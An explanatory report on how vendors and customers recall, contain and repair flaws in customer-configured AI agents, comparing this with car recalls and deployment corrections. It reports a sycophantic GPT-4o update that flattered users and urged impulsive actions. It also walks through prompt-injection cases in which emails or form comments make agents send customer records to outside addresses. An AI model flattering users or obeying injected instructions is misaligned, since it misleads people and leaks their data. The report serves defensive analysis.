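# Recalling and repairing AI agents that customers have configured

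## What a customer-configured agent is and who controls each part

An AI agent is software in which a language model picks the next step and other programs carry it out, such as by searching a database, updating a file or sending a message. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus the "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. A business does not have to write the scaffolding itself. Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow and others sell platforms on which an employee can build an agent by describing the job in plain language and connecting the agent to the company's data.

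The vendor is the company that sells the platform, and the customer is the organisation that builds agents on it. Within the customer organisation, a maker builds each agent, often without security training. The maker chooses the agent's instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and audience. These choices form the agent's configuration, and an agent whose configuration comes from the customer is a customer-configured agent.

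When a carmaker discovers a dangerous flaw in cars already on the road, it can run a recall in which it traces the affected cars, notifies the owners, fits the same new part to each car and tracks how many have been repaired. An agent vendor can fix a flaw in its own code even faster, by correcting it once on its own servers. But much of what makes an agent dangerous is in its configuration, which varies across thousands of agents, and only the customer understands an agent's job well enough to change that configuration safely.

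These agents also run with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products, 13 of them platforms for business workflows. A person designing an agent on such a platform sets its triggers, actions and guardrails by hand. On six of the 30 products, an event such as a new email can then start the finished agent, which works through the task with nobody involved.

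### A support agent and its five layers

Suppose the support team at a retailer builds an agent to answer customers' email. When a message arrives, the platform starts the agent, joins the message to the maker's instructions and passes both to the model. The model outputs a request for the sender's order history, so the platform logs in to the customer database with a stored credential, fetches the record and returns it to the model. The model drafts a reply. The platform sends it either immediately or after an employee approves it, depending on a setting the maker chose.

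Anyone with an email account can send text to this agent, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, text placed in material an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. This can happen because the model receives the maker's instructions and the stranger's message together as text, and it cannot reliably avoid treating the stranger's words as instructions. Microsoft's security researchers give an email that an agent is summarising as a typical place for such text.

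The same researchers list the parts of such an agent as models, platforms, tools, knowledge sources, guardrails and identities. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides an agent into the model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. Those lists suit someone looking for weak points, but someone who has to repair agents will find it more useful to sort the parts by who can change them. That gives five layers: the model, the platform code, the configuration, the stored memory and credentials, and the changes the agent has already made in outside systems.

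The retailer has the least control over the model. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the company that can inspect and retrain the model is often neither the vendor nor the customer. In those cases, the vendor and customer see only the model's inputs and outputs. They may be able to switch models. Nine of the 30 products let users choose among providers, while HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for sales and marketing agents, automatically selects among OpenAI's models. A new model version might have a flaw, such as being more likely than the old one to follow instructions hidden in emails. The retailer's settings would not have changed, and every other agent using that version would have the same weakness on the same day.

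The platform code runs around the model. It starts the agent, assembles its input, calls its tools and checks its permissions. The vendor can see and change this code, but customers mostly cannot, since 23 of the 30 indexed products are fully closed source. A flaw here is an ordinary software bug. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe one in a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets, where the system checks permissions when it starts up and then keeps using the stored answer. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, uses the outdated permission to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The organisation also contributed to the damage by connecting the scheduling component without a proper review and giving it broad access, and fixing the bug would not change those configuration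 choices.

Configuration flaws are harder to recognise because every setting works as labelled. Microsoft's security team lists ten misconfigurations that it finds repeatedly in agents built on Copilot Studio, the company's agent builder, and one closely matches the retailer's case. If the model's output sets an email's recipient at the moment of sending, a successful prompt injection can direct internal data to an outside address. People who build agents often add email actions for testing or notifications and never restrict the recipient field. In another example from the same post, a support employee connects a help-desk agent to an internal database and turns off the login requirement because only colleagues will use it. This simple agent has more than half of the ten risks. Microsoft doesn't report how common any of the ten is, and it sells the software that detects them, so the list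 is better evidence that these mistakes occur than of how often they do.

The maker and the customer's administrators can see the configuration and change it. On a hosted platform, the settings are also stored on the vendor's machines, and vendors do measure what runs there. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) is based partly on Microsoft's telemetry, which measured active agents built with Copilot Studio and a simpler tool, Agent Builder. A vendor could therefore probably tell that the retailer's agent has an email connector and no approval step. It could not tell from the settings whether the approval step was left out by mistake or because the agent was meant to reply without one, or what would happen on a Monday morning if 3,000 replies suddenly had to wait for a human. So although the vendor may well be able to change the setting, it doesn't know enough to do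 so safely.

Vendors also leave a good deal of protection to this layer. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents tend to have built-in guardrails, while builder platforms generally offer them as optional modules. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe how to set up guardrails but describe no sandboxing, meaning a sealed environment that limits what a misbehaving agent can reach. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* entry reports that ServiceNow customers define who may invoke an agent and which data it can use, and it lists the platform's background guardrails as "unclear". Defaults help somewhat on HubSpot's Breeze, which requires approval for actions unless the user decides otherwise, though agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

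An agent in use also accumulates memory, which is optional on many platforms, and holds credentials, the keys and tokens it uses to log in to other systems. The customer manages both, and the vendor usually stores them. Whoever runs a system the agent logs in to, such as a database or mailbox, can also cancel the credential for that system. Correcting the agent's instructions doesn't change its memory or credentials. If a malicious email has planted a false "fact" in the memory of the retailer's agent (say, that refund requests go to a certain address), it can still affect replies after the maker has rewritten the instructions.

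Credential problems are harder to notice. Microsoft warns that when an agent runs on its maker's personal login, everyone who uses the agent gets the maker's access. Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's login by default, and the maker sees a warning if they change this. The default gives the retailer little protection, because its agent starts when mail arrives and has no signed-in user. The agent must run on the maker's login or its own identity. Some makers also paste passwords or keys into the agent's logic, where anyone who can read its definition can copy them.

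The last layer is outside the agent and consists of emails already sent, addresses already overwritten in the customer database and refunds already paid. NIST calls such persistent changes outside the agent system "external state". The owners of those outside systems can see the changes and sometimes reverse them, but nobody can undo a disclosure once a stranger has read it. The vendor has at most a log. Finding the damage also takes work because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, actions taken under a trusted agent's identity leave audit records that look legitimate. In January 2026 NIST was still asking companies how they undo an agent's unwanted actions, which suggests that it knew of no settled method.

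### Shared responsibility

Cloud computing has a similar division of control, which the industry handles through shared responsibility. The vendor secures the platform, and the customer secures what it puts there and how it configures it. The division depends on the type of service. A customer that rents bare computing power must secure nearly everything it runs on it, while one that rents a finished application still has some security duties, but far fewer. In Microsoft's version, the customer is always responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access management.

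For AI services, Microsoft is responsible for infrastructure, model hosting and platform-level safeguards. Customers are responsible for how they use AI, which Microsoft expressly says includes mitigating prompt injection. Configured agents don't fit well into the older service categories. In its e-book on AI security, Microsoft classifies its ready-made Copilot assistant as a finished application and a model the customer builds for itself as rented infrastructure. The retailer's agent has features of both, since the vendor runs all the software but the customer designed what the agent does.

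The division is also less settled than the diagrams suggest. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* reports that when one company's researchers disclosed vulnerabilities to AI vendors, almost all of the vendors replied that anything beyond the model itself, including prompt injection, was out of scope. The column's author works at that company, which looks for such flaws, so this is a single account from an interested party. Still, the vendors' reply and Microsoft's published division both leave prompt injection to the customer, which is awkward because the retailer cannot retrain the model to resist hostile email. It can only limit the harm, by narrowing what the agent may read or having a person approve messages before they are sent. The vendor can filter incoming text for known attacks, as Copilot Studio does, but it cannot judge whether a support agent ought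 to see payment histories. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a "joint product" of platform and business user, with neither fully controlling or seeing the other's contribution. Shared responsibility therefore assigns duties to each party without giving either the means to carry out all of them, and liability depends on law and contract.

### Hosted and self-hosted agents

So far the retailer's agent has run on the vendor's servers, but the retailer could instead self-host it on its own machines. Seven of the 30 products in the index have published code for their agent frameworks, including n8n, a German workflow builder. Using published code is one way for a customer to run its own copy. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, an organisation that runs only its own hardware and software is 100 percent responsible for security.

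Few self-hosted agents go that far. An agent on the retailer's machines may still send each email to a commercial model, which its developer can change overnight. The platform code is the part that clearly moves under the retailer's control.

| Layer | Hosted by the vendor | Self-hosted by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer changes it; the vendor or customer may choose which one to use | The same for a commercial model reached over the internet; the customer controls a model on its own machines |
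| Platform code | The vendor corrects it on its own servers | The vendor publishes a new version and each customer must install it |
| Configuration | The customer sets it; the vendor stores it | The customer sets and stores it, normally out of the vendor's sight |
| Memory and credentials | The customer manages them; the vendor usually stores them | The customer manages and stores them |
| Changes in outside systems | Their owners may be able to reverse them | Their owners may be able to reverse them |

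A customer that hosts its own agent gains control over it but loses the vendor's help. A bug that the vendor could have fixed overnight remains until someone at the retailer installs the update, and the vendor may not know that the retailer's copy exists.

### How many agents there are

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its service for overseeing agents, since the launch in May. This is Microsoft's own count. It excludes unregistered agents and does not show how many of the registered ones are in use. It includes agents from other companies' platforms, and Microsoft notes that each platform may have its own console and record.

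Figures per organisation are far smaller, and they differ. Salesforce reports an average of 12 agents from a survey of 1,050 IT leaders at large companies. *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, from Jitterbit, another software vendor, reports 28 from a 2026 survey of more than 1,500 IT decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil. The two surveys covered different people, and an IT leader can report only the agents that the IT department knows about.

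To see what repair involves at scale, suppose a vendor hosts 20,000 customer-configured agents for 1,000 customers. These numbers are invented, although the average of 20 agents per customer falls between the two survey results. Like the retailer's support agent, 6,000 of the agents read email from outside, can look up sensitive records, and send messages without anyone's approval. The other 14,000 lack at least one of these three features. Some summarise internal meetings, and some draft replies that an employee checks and sends.

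Suppose all 20,000 agents use the same model, and a new version of it is easier to hijack through email. The model's developer can correct that version, or the vendor can go back to the previous one, and either step reaches every agent. Until then, a stranger who emails any of the 6,000 agents could receive someone else's records in reply. Those 6,000 will still have the same three settings after the correction, so another weakness of this kind could expose records again. They average six per customer, but real agents would be distributed unevenly. A few large support departments might run hundreds, and many customers none.

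## Why recall works for a single product and breaks down for configured agents

A recall has five steps. The supplier defines the defect, lists the affected units, notifies the people who hold them, supplies one remedy and verifies completion.

American car recalls follow these steps closely because federal rules require most of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes the procedure in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). A manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a report identifying the vehicles, the danger and a free remedy. Within 60 days it must write to owners by first-class mail. If the parts aren't ready by then, it still sends the letter, and sends another when they are. It then reports the number of repaired vehicles every quarter for two years and every year for three more.

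The procedure depends on the units being alike. One description of the defect has to fit every car on the list, and one part or piece of software has to fix them all. A software fix is easier to deliver, because the supplier can send it without asking owners to visit a garage.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, some built as early as 2012, over Autosteer, a feature that steers the car while the driver remains responsible for it. Autosteer and adaptive cruise control together make up Autopilot. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It estimates that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, since they all ran the same feature.

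Agreeing on that description took more than two years. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 into eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023 but said it did not concur with the agency's analysis. They disagreed about how people used the cars, which is harder to settle than whether a part such as a bolt has cracked.

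The remaining steps went quickly. Cars on the production line received new software from midday on 7 December. Tesla planned to start sending it wirelessly to cars already on the road on or shortly after 12 December, and to post the owners' letters on 10 February 2024, so the remedy could arrive two months before the notice. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 cars, or 89.7%, by its first quarterly report, and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by January 2026. Tesla listed no car as scrapped, stolen or exported in those two years, which is unlikely for two million cars, so some of the 23,728 still outstanding have probably left the road.

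By then, NHTSA had questioned whether the remedy worked. It opened a new inquiry on 25 April 2024, citing crashes in cars that already had the new software (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In a letter to Tesla eleven days later, it counted 20 such crashes (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost its grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

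One part of the remedy, a new setting, addressed that last kind of crash. When the setting is on, an accidental nudge of the wheel switches off the cruise control as well, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice. But Tesla left the setting off in cars already on the road. Drivers had to find it in a menu, and they could switch it off again, even while driving. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety quoted by Fortune (2024), understood the agency to be asking in its letter how something could count as a remedy if it wasn't turned on.

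NHTSA also tested the cars with the cabin camera covered and could find no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update. These were reasons to investigate, but they do not show that the remedy failed. Twenty crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the remedied cars had driven, and the agency asked Tesla for that mileage. It also asked how many cars had the optional setting switched on each week, because the 98.8% completion rate counts cars that received the software, whether or not the setting was on.

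### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A model on its developer's servers is even easier to recall than software in a car. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company watched early usage for two days and had decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

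ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything. OpenAI did not need a list of users, and it could confirm that the recall was complete by checking which version was handling its traffic.

Defining the defect was the hard step here too. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI could roll back the update before working this out because it had a complete earlier model that it was willing to give to everyone. The rollback did not correct advice that people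 had already received and perhaps followed.

### When owners have to act

Completion rates are much lower when the remedy requires a visit to a garage. NHTSA calculated that 61% of the vehicles major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had been remedied by the fifth quarterly report. The annual figure ranged from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those in 2022.

Tesla's own recalls show a similar contrast between software and physical repairs. The Autopilot recall was 98.4% complete at its fifth quarterly report. A second software recall, covering 1.85 million cars that might fail to detect an unlatched hood, was 98.9% complete, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). A recall of 487 cars whose air bags might tear was only 69.8% complete, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026). That recall is tiny, but its rate is typical of physical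 repairs.

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, notes that federal law does not require individuals to repair a recalled car. The manufacturer's chances of getting a car repaired also depend on whether it still has a relationship with the owner. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, the completion rate was 84% where the oldest car was no more than three years old and 34% where the oldest was between four and nine. NHTSA suggests this is because new cars return to the dealer for servicing and the dealer knows who bought them, while older cars change hands. Age alone cannot explain the difference, because the rate was 63% where the oldest car was ten or more.

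Completion also fell with delay, from roughly 80% when a remedy was available within 60 days of the manufacturer's report to roughly 50% when it took a year.

Manufacturers can raise these rates with sustained effort. Faulty Takata air bags killed 27 people in the United States, and the recall grew to 67 million air bags across 19 manufacturers. Under pressure from NHTSA, the manufacturers contacted owners at least once a month by post, phone, email and social media. They also told owners about free loan cars, towing and mobile repairs. GAO reports that this brought completion to almost 80%. Even so, about a fifth remained unrepaired.

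### Taking the support agent through the same steps

Suppose the vendor in the earlier example tries to recall the 6,000 agents that read outside email and can look up sensitive records and send messages without approval. These include the retailer's.

The defect in the retailer's agent is hard to define because no part of the agent is broken. The danger comes from the combination of three settings. The agent has to read customers' email to do its job and look up orders to answer them, and the retailer built it so that nobody would have to approve each reply. If each setting is a yes-or-no choice, there are eight combinations, and only one has the flaw. Ten such settings would give 1,024 combinations, and the vendor would have to decide which of them to call defective. The vendor also has to decide which records count as sensitive. It can see that an agent connects to a database but may not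 know whether the database holds home addresses or shop opening hours.

OpenAI's update also seems to have gone wrong through a combination of sensible choices, but that combination was in one model, which OpenAI owned. Here, thousands of makers have independently made the same combination of choices, for different reasons.

**Listing the affected units.** The vendor can search the configurations on its own servers, which gives it an advantage over a carmaker tracing old cars. But the search can miss agents that work in a chain. If one agent reads the email, a second looks up the record and a third sends the reply, none of them has all three settings, but together they carry the same risk as a single agent that does. The search also misses self-hosted copies and agents that the customer built on another company's platform, and the customer's IT department may not know about all of these either.

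The vendor can send a recall notice to the agent's maker and to the customer's administrators, but the maker may have changed jobs or left the company. An old car may also have changed hands, but it still has a driver who sees the warning lights and might hear about the recall on the news. An agent that starts whenever an email arrives can run for months after the last person who understood it has left. An administrator who receives the notice may not know what the agent does and would therefore be reluctant to change it.

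Requiring approval before every message would close the gap in all 6,000 agents. This would work for the retailer if it had enough staff to check the replies, but another customer's agent might warn people about power cuts at three in the morning, when nobody is there to approve the messages. The vendor could instead let agents write only to the address that contacted them, which would suit the retailer but would break an agent that forwards delivery problems to a courier. Cutting off access to records would make all the agents safer but many of them useless. Each customer needs to choose among these changes, so the vendor can't send out one corrected version as Tesla and OpenAI did.

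**Verifying completion.** The vendor can check whether an approval step is switched on, but not whether the employee reads the messages before approving them. A maker who finds that replies are piling up can also turn approval off again, just as a Tesla driver could reverse part of the Autopilot remedy from a menu. Sending the agent a hostile email would be a more direct test, but the model may ignore the email's instructions on one attempt and follow them on the next, so passing once is weak evidence that the repair works.

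### How the losses multiply

These failures compound because an agent is repaired only if every stage succeeds. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 6,000 agents has a different owner. The vendor and its customers find 60% of the agents and reach the owners of 70% of those. Half of the owners they reach act, and 90% of their fixes last.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Agents remaining |
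|---|---:|---:|
| Agents with the flaw | | 6,000 |
| Found | 60% | 3,600 |
| Owner reached | 70% of those found | 2,520 |
| Owner acts | 50% of those reached | 1,260 |
| Fix lasts | 90% of those fixed | 1,134 |

Although each of the four rates is at least 50%, their product is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.189, so the recall repairs 18.9% of the agents and leaves 4,866 with the flaw.

Each fraction is conditional on the one before it. The 70% is the share of found agents whose owners are reached, not the share of all 6,000. Those owners account for 2,520 agents, which is 42% of the original 6,000. Multiplying the 60% by that 42% would incorrectly give about 25%, because it would count the unfound agents as losses twice.

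The four percentages are invented, and real ones could be better or worse, but they show that some improvements would help much more than others. If every owner the vendor reached took action, the number of lasting repairs would double to 2,268. Making every fix permanent would add only 126. Even if all four rates were 90%, more than 2,000 agents would still have the flaw.

An agent that is hard to find is probably neglected, so its owner may also be hard to reach. A better search would find more of these agents, which could lower the rates at later stages. But one administrator at a large company might repair hundreds of agents in a week, which would make the total much better than in a calculation with one owner per agent.

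### Deployment corrections

Most of these losses occur because the repair waits for someone at the customer to act. The vendor controls the servers, so it can do something in the meantime. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that AI developers prepare a graded set of five kinds of restriction to apply when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The paper is about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with designing a pathogen, but a vendor of agents could use the same kinds of restriction.

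| Kind of correction | Examples in the proposal | What it could do to the 6,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular users, or admit only an approved list | Agents keep running only at customers the vendor has approved |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts or tool calls in a given time | A mass leak slows down, but one email can still expose one record |
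| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, or stop a model from carrying out tasks by itself | Agents draft replies and an employee sends them |
| Use case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes uses, or limit the tools a model can reach | Agents answer general questions without looking up records |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model or cut the power to it | All replies stop |

A developer can combine these measures and apply them to only some users. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts its users may send per hour, and people start building autonomous agents on its model. Journalists discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a pre-approved list of safety-critical customers. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss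 backup systems, and lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further controls.

The company can respond that way only because it prepared. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a restriction and who may order it. Contracts should permit the restrictions, and customers in critical fields should have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A later paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), repeats the proposal and stresses that it depends on continuous logging and monitoring.

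The approach has limits that matter more for configured agents than for a single model. It works only while the developer controls access, so it does not cover downloadable models, and an agent vendor likewise could not restrict a self-hosted copy of its platform. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a developer can identify its paying users fairly easily but may struggle to identify the people who use those customers' applications. They warn that customers may neglect their backup systems even when a contract requires them. Restricting an agent also leaves its configuration unchanged, so the danger returns when the vendor lifts the restriction.

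### Switching everything off

A hosted vendor could switch off every affected agent in an afternoon, without tracing any makers or waiting for anyone to act. In the example, this would raise the share of agents that can no longer leak records from 18.9% to 100%.

This is a serious argument, and in an emergency it may be decisive. If strangers are already extracting records from hundreds of agents, stopping them matters more than avoiding a few hours of unanswered email. Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges likewise have mechanisms that halt operations when continuing could be catastrophic.

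Selective measures can also fail. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers are defeating a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers limiting access to approved customers but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

If the vendor cannot tell which agents have the dangerous combination and switches off all 20,000, it also stops the 14,000 sound ones. A perfect list of the 6,000 flawed agents would prevent that, but it would still include some that are safe in practice, such as one whose owner has a separate filter that blocks personal data in outgoing mail. Even the flawed agents spend nearly all their time on legitimate work. Switching off the retailer's agent would create a backlog of complaints. The consequences could be far worse for a hospital that uses an agent to pass on urgent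 messages.

O'Brien and colleagues likewise argue that shutting down a model is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications, which in some industries could lead to deaths. Shutdown can also drive customers to a competitor, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate. They observe that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much had come to depend on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products. Customers already depend in this way on agents that run their daily business processes.

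One advantage of switching agents off, compared with sending a warning letter, is that people notice. Someone at the retailer will ask why the replies have stopped, so the vendor will hear from owners it could never have traced. But those owners will want their agents back quickly, and a maker under pressure may rebuild the same agent, with the same three settings, on another platform.

The off switch is therefore useful for containing a flaw briefly, but it is a poor substitute for repair. It disrupts customers less if the vendor can identify the dangerous agents and customers have another way to do the work. In the example, the vendor could leave the 14,000 alone and disable only automatic sending in the 6,000, so that the retailer's agent would keep drafting replies for employees to check. The retailer would then have to decide whether to ever let its agent send replies by itself again.

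## What the vendor can fix centrally

A vendor can contain a flaw by switching agents off, but it can make some repairs while the agents keep running. A central fix is a change the vendor makes once, on its own systems, that takes effect for many customers. The vendor can patch the platform's code, update the model or the filters around it, change a default setting, or enforce a policy on existing agents.

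Two findings about ServiceNow's platform show that whether a vendor fixes a flaw centrally can depend on the kind of flaw. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, reported both in 2025. One was a bug that let a stranger impersonate any user, and ServiceNow fixed it within a week on most of the systems it hosts. The other came from default settings that let one agent enlist another. ServiceNow said these settings worked as intended and left customers to change them.

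| Central fix | What changes | Which agents it reaches | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to hosted code | The platform software on the vendor's servers | Every agent on the servers the vendor updates | Agents and connections that relied on the old behaviour |
| Update to the model or its filters | How the model responds, or which text gets to it | Every agent that uses that model or filter | Tasks the old model did well, and genuine messages that look suspicious |
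| New default | The setting a new agent starts with | Often only agents built afterwards | Little at first, though makers of new agents may have more to set up |
| Enforced policy | What the platform lets any agent do | New and existing agents that the policy covers | Any agent whose job requires the forbidden action |

### Patching hosted code

ServiceNow's customers use its software to run help desks and other internal services. Outside programs such as Slack can pass messages to its chatbot, and ServiceNow extended this link so that these programs could also reach AI agents. AppOmni describes two mistakes in the extension. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret credential to every customer, so anyone who obtained it could contact any customer's system. The platform also accepted an email address as proof of who was writing. Together, the mistakes let a stranger give agents orders in an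 administrator's name.

Costello demonstrated this by using an agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer to create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the impostor could provide it. The attack worked even if a customer had never used the agent, because the platform would run any agent whose status was "active".

Costello reported the bug on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials, removed the supplied agent, and emailed customers about the fix on 30 October. Makers at hosted customers didn't have to understand the bug or do anything about it. The repair caused some disruption, though this was minor compared with a stranger becoming an administrator. Customers that used the supplied agent for real work lost it, and any outside program that still relied on the old credential would have stopped connecting.

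Even on ServiceNow's own servers, the fix did not reach every customer in the same way. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company updated "most hosted instances" (an instance is one customer's copy of the platform) and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug before then. ServiceNow describes the flaw under the number CVE-2025-12420 in the public catalogue of software flaws run by MITRE (2026), a US non-profit. There, the company mentions updates for self-hosted customers, partners and "hosted customers with unique configurations", and urges anyone who has not installed the update to do so. AppOmni tells hosted customers that they don't need to do anything, which is probably right for most of them, but a customer with an unusual set-up would be wise to check.

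Self-hosted customers had to install the update themselves. ServiceNow published the catalogue entry on 12 January 2026, 74 days after it fixed the systems it hosts. A self-hosted customer that missed the October email could have run the unpatched software for all that time, with a flaw that ServiceNow rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. From January, attackers could also read about the flaw.

A vendor can repair hosted code with even less involvement from customers. In 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker steal email once a user clicked a link. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that all customers had the fix before the researchers published their findings, and that nobody had to change a setting or install anything. However, the assistant is Microsoft's own product, so its customers had not designed what it did.

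A patch leaves more problems unfixed when customers have configured the agents themselves. AppOmni calls ServiceNow's changes "point-in-time fixes" because customers can still build an agent as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed, or write their own connection with an equally weak identity check. ServiceNow lets customers require a second proof of identity on these connections. But according to AppOmni, the setting works only if the script that links an outside user to an account also contains the steps that carry out the check, so someone at the customer has to read the script.

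### Updating the model or its filters

An agent can also leak data without any bug of this kind. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a test by the security company Zenity on an agent much like the retailer's. Zenity copied a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio and Microsoft had showcased. The copy responded to any email and could look up customer records in Salesforce. When the researchers sent it an email containing hidden instructions, it sent complete customer records to an outside address without a user having to click on anything.

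Zenity reported this to Microsoft on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity confirmed that the original emails no longer worked. Microsoft did not explain what it had changed, but Zenity inferred from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter that looks for injected instructions and blocks them before the agent reads them.

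A filter on the vendor's servers can protect every agent whose incoming text passes through it. The vendor can update the filter without touching anyone's configuration, but this also means the dangerous configuration stays in place. Sharbat argues that attackers can always rephrase an instruction, change its tone or write it in another language, so blocking known wordings cannot end prompt injection.

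Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an independent commentary for Microsoft administrators, is generally suspicious of security companies' reports but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. It agrees that the fix stops the attack as described and that attackers will find others. It also makes a good case that the vendor should do this work, because outside companies can use only the data and connections Microsoft makes available.

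Later evidence supports the prediction, although it comes from companies in the same business. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a simple prompt injection that, in December, almost eight months after Microsoft's fix, got a Copilot Studio agent to reveal credit card data and book a trip for $0. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar injections. The tests show that such attacks were possible after the fix, but not how often attackers succeed against agents in ordinary use.

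In November 2025, another security company, Capsule Security, reported a related flaw in Copilot Studio agents that process forms on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. A person filling in a form could make the agent email customer data to an outside address by writing instructions in a comment field. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, a news aggregator. Microsoft also gave it an official number, CVE-2026-21520. Capsule called it "highly unusual" to assign one for prompt injection on a platform for building agents. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives only a dash for the affected version. Customers of a hosted product have no version to compare, so they have to trust that the vendor has repaired it.

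Claw Times reports that this patch did not fully stop data leaks, but its evidence is weak. In Capsule's testing, Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still went out because the agent sent it through a legitimate Outlook action. Claw Times does not say whether the test took place before or after the patch, and a test from before would not show whether the patch worked. In either case, the test shows that detecting an attack is not enough if the platform still sends the email.

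Filters also block some genuine emails. Suppose a vendor's filter wrongly blocks one genuine email in a thousand, and the 6,000 risky agents in the earlier example each receive 100 genuine emails a day. The filter would block 600 genuine emails every day, some from customers with urgent problems. Making it less strict would let more attacks through.

Replacing the model carries a wider risk because a new version may respond differently to an agent's existing instructions. A customer may have spent weeks adjusting those instructions until the old model wrote replies in the right form. A vendor cannot count on testing to find every such change, because the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had looked good in automated tests before its release.

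### Why a model cannot be patched like a line of code

When ServiceNow repaired its impersonation bug, its engineers could identify the shared credential, replace it, and check that the old one no longer worked. A model has no comparable part that engineers can identify, replace and test. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to the US government from the think tank CNAS, describes how agents differ from conventional software.

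Engineers can trace a conventional program's failure to particular lines of code, because its behaviour is written as explicit rules and the same input gives the same output. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters acting together, and its output can vary for the same input. If the model follows instructions in a hostile email, engineers can't trace the failure to a single parameter. Developers can retrain the model on examples of such emails, but Hayum and colleagues point out that it is still hard to confirm that the vulnerability has gone or that the correction carries over to other contexts. The vendor may not even realise that there is anything to fix, because a compromised agent may produce output that looks normal.

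Testing the retrained model settles little, because a test covers only the wording used and cannot rule out a low failure rate. Suppose a vendor sends the model the same hostile email 300 times and it resists every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The test therefore makes a failure rate above 1% unlikely, but not one slightly below it. At a rate of 0.9%, an attacker who sent the email once to each of the 6,000 agents could expect about 54 of them to obey.

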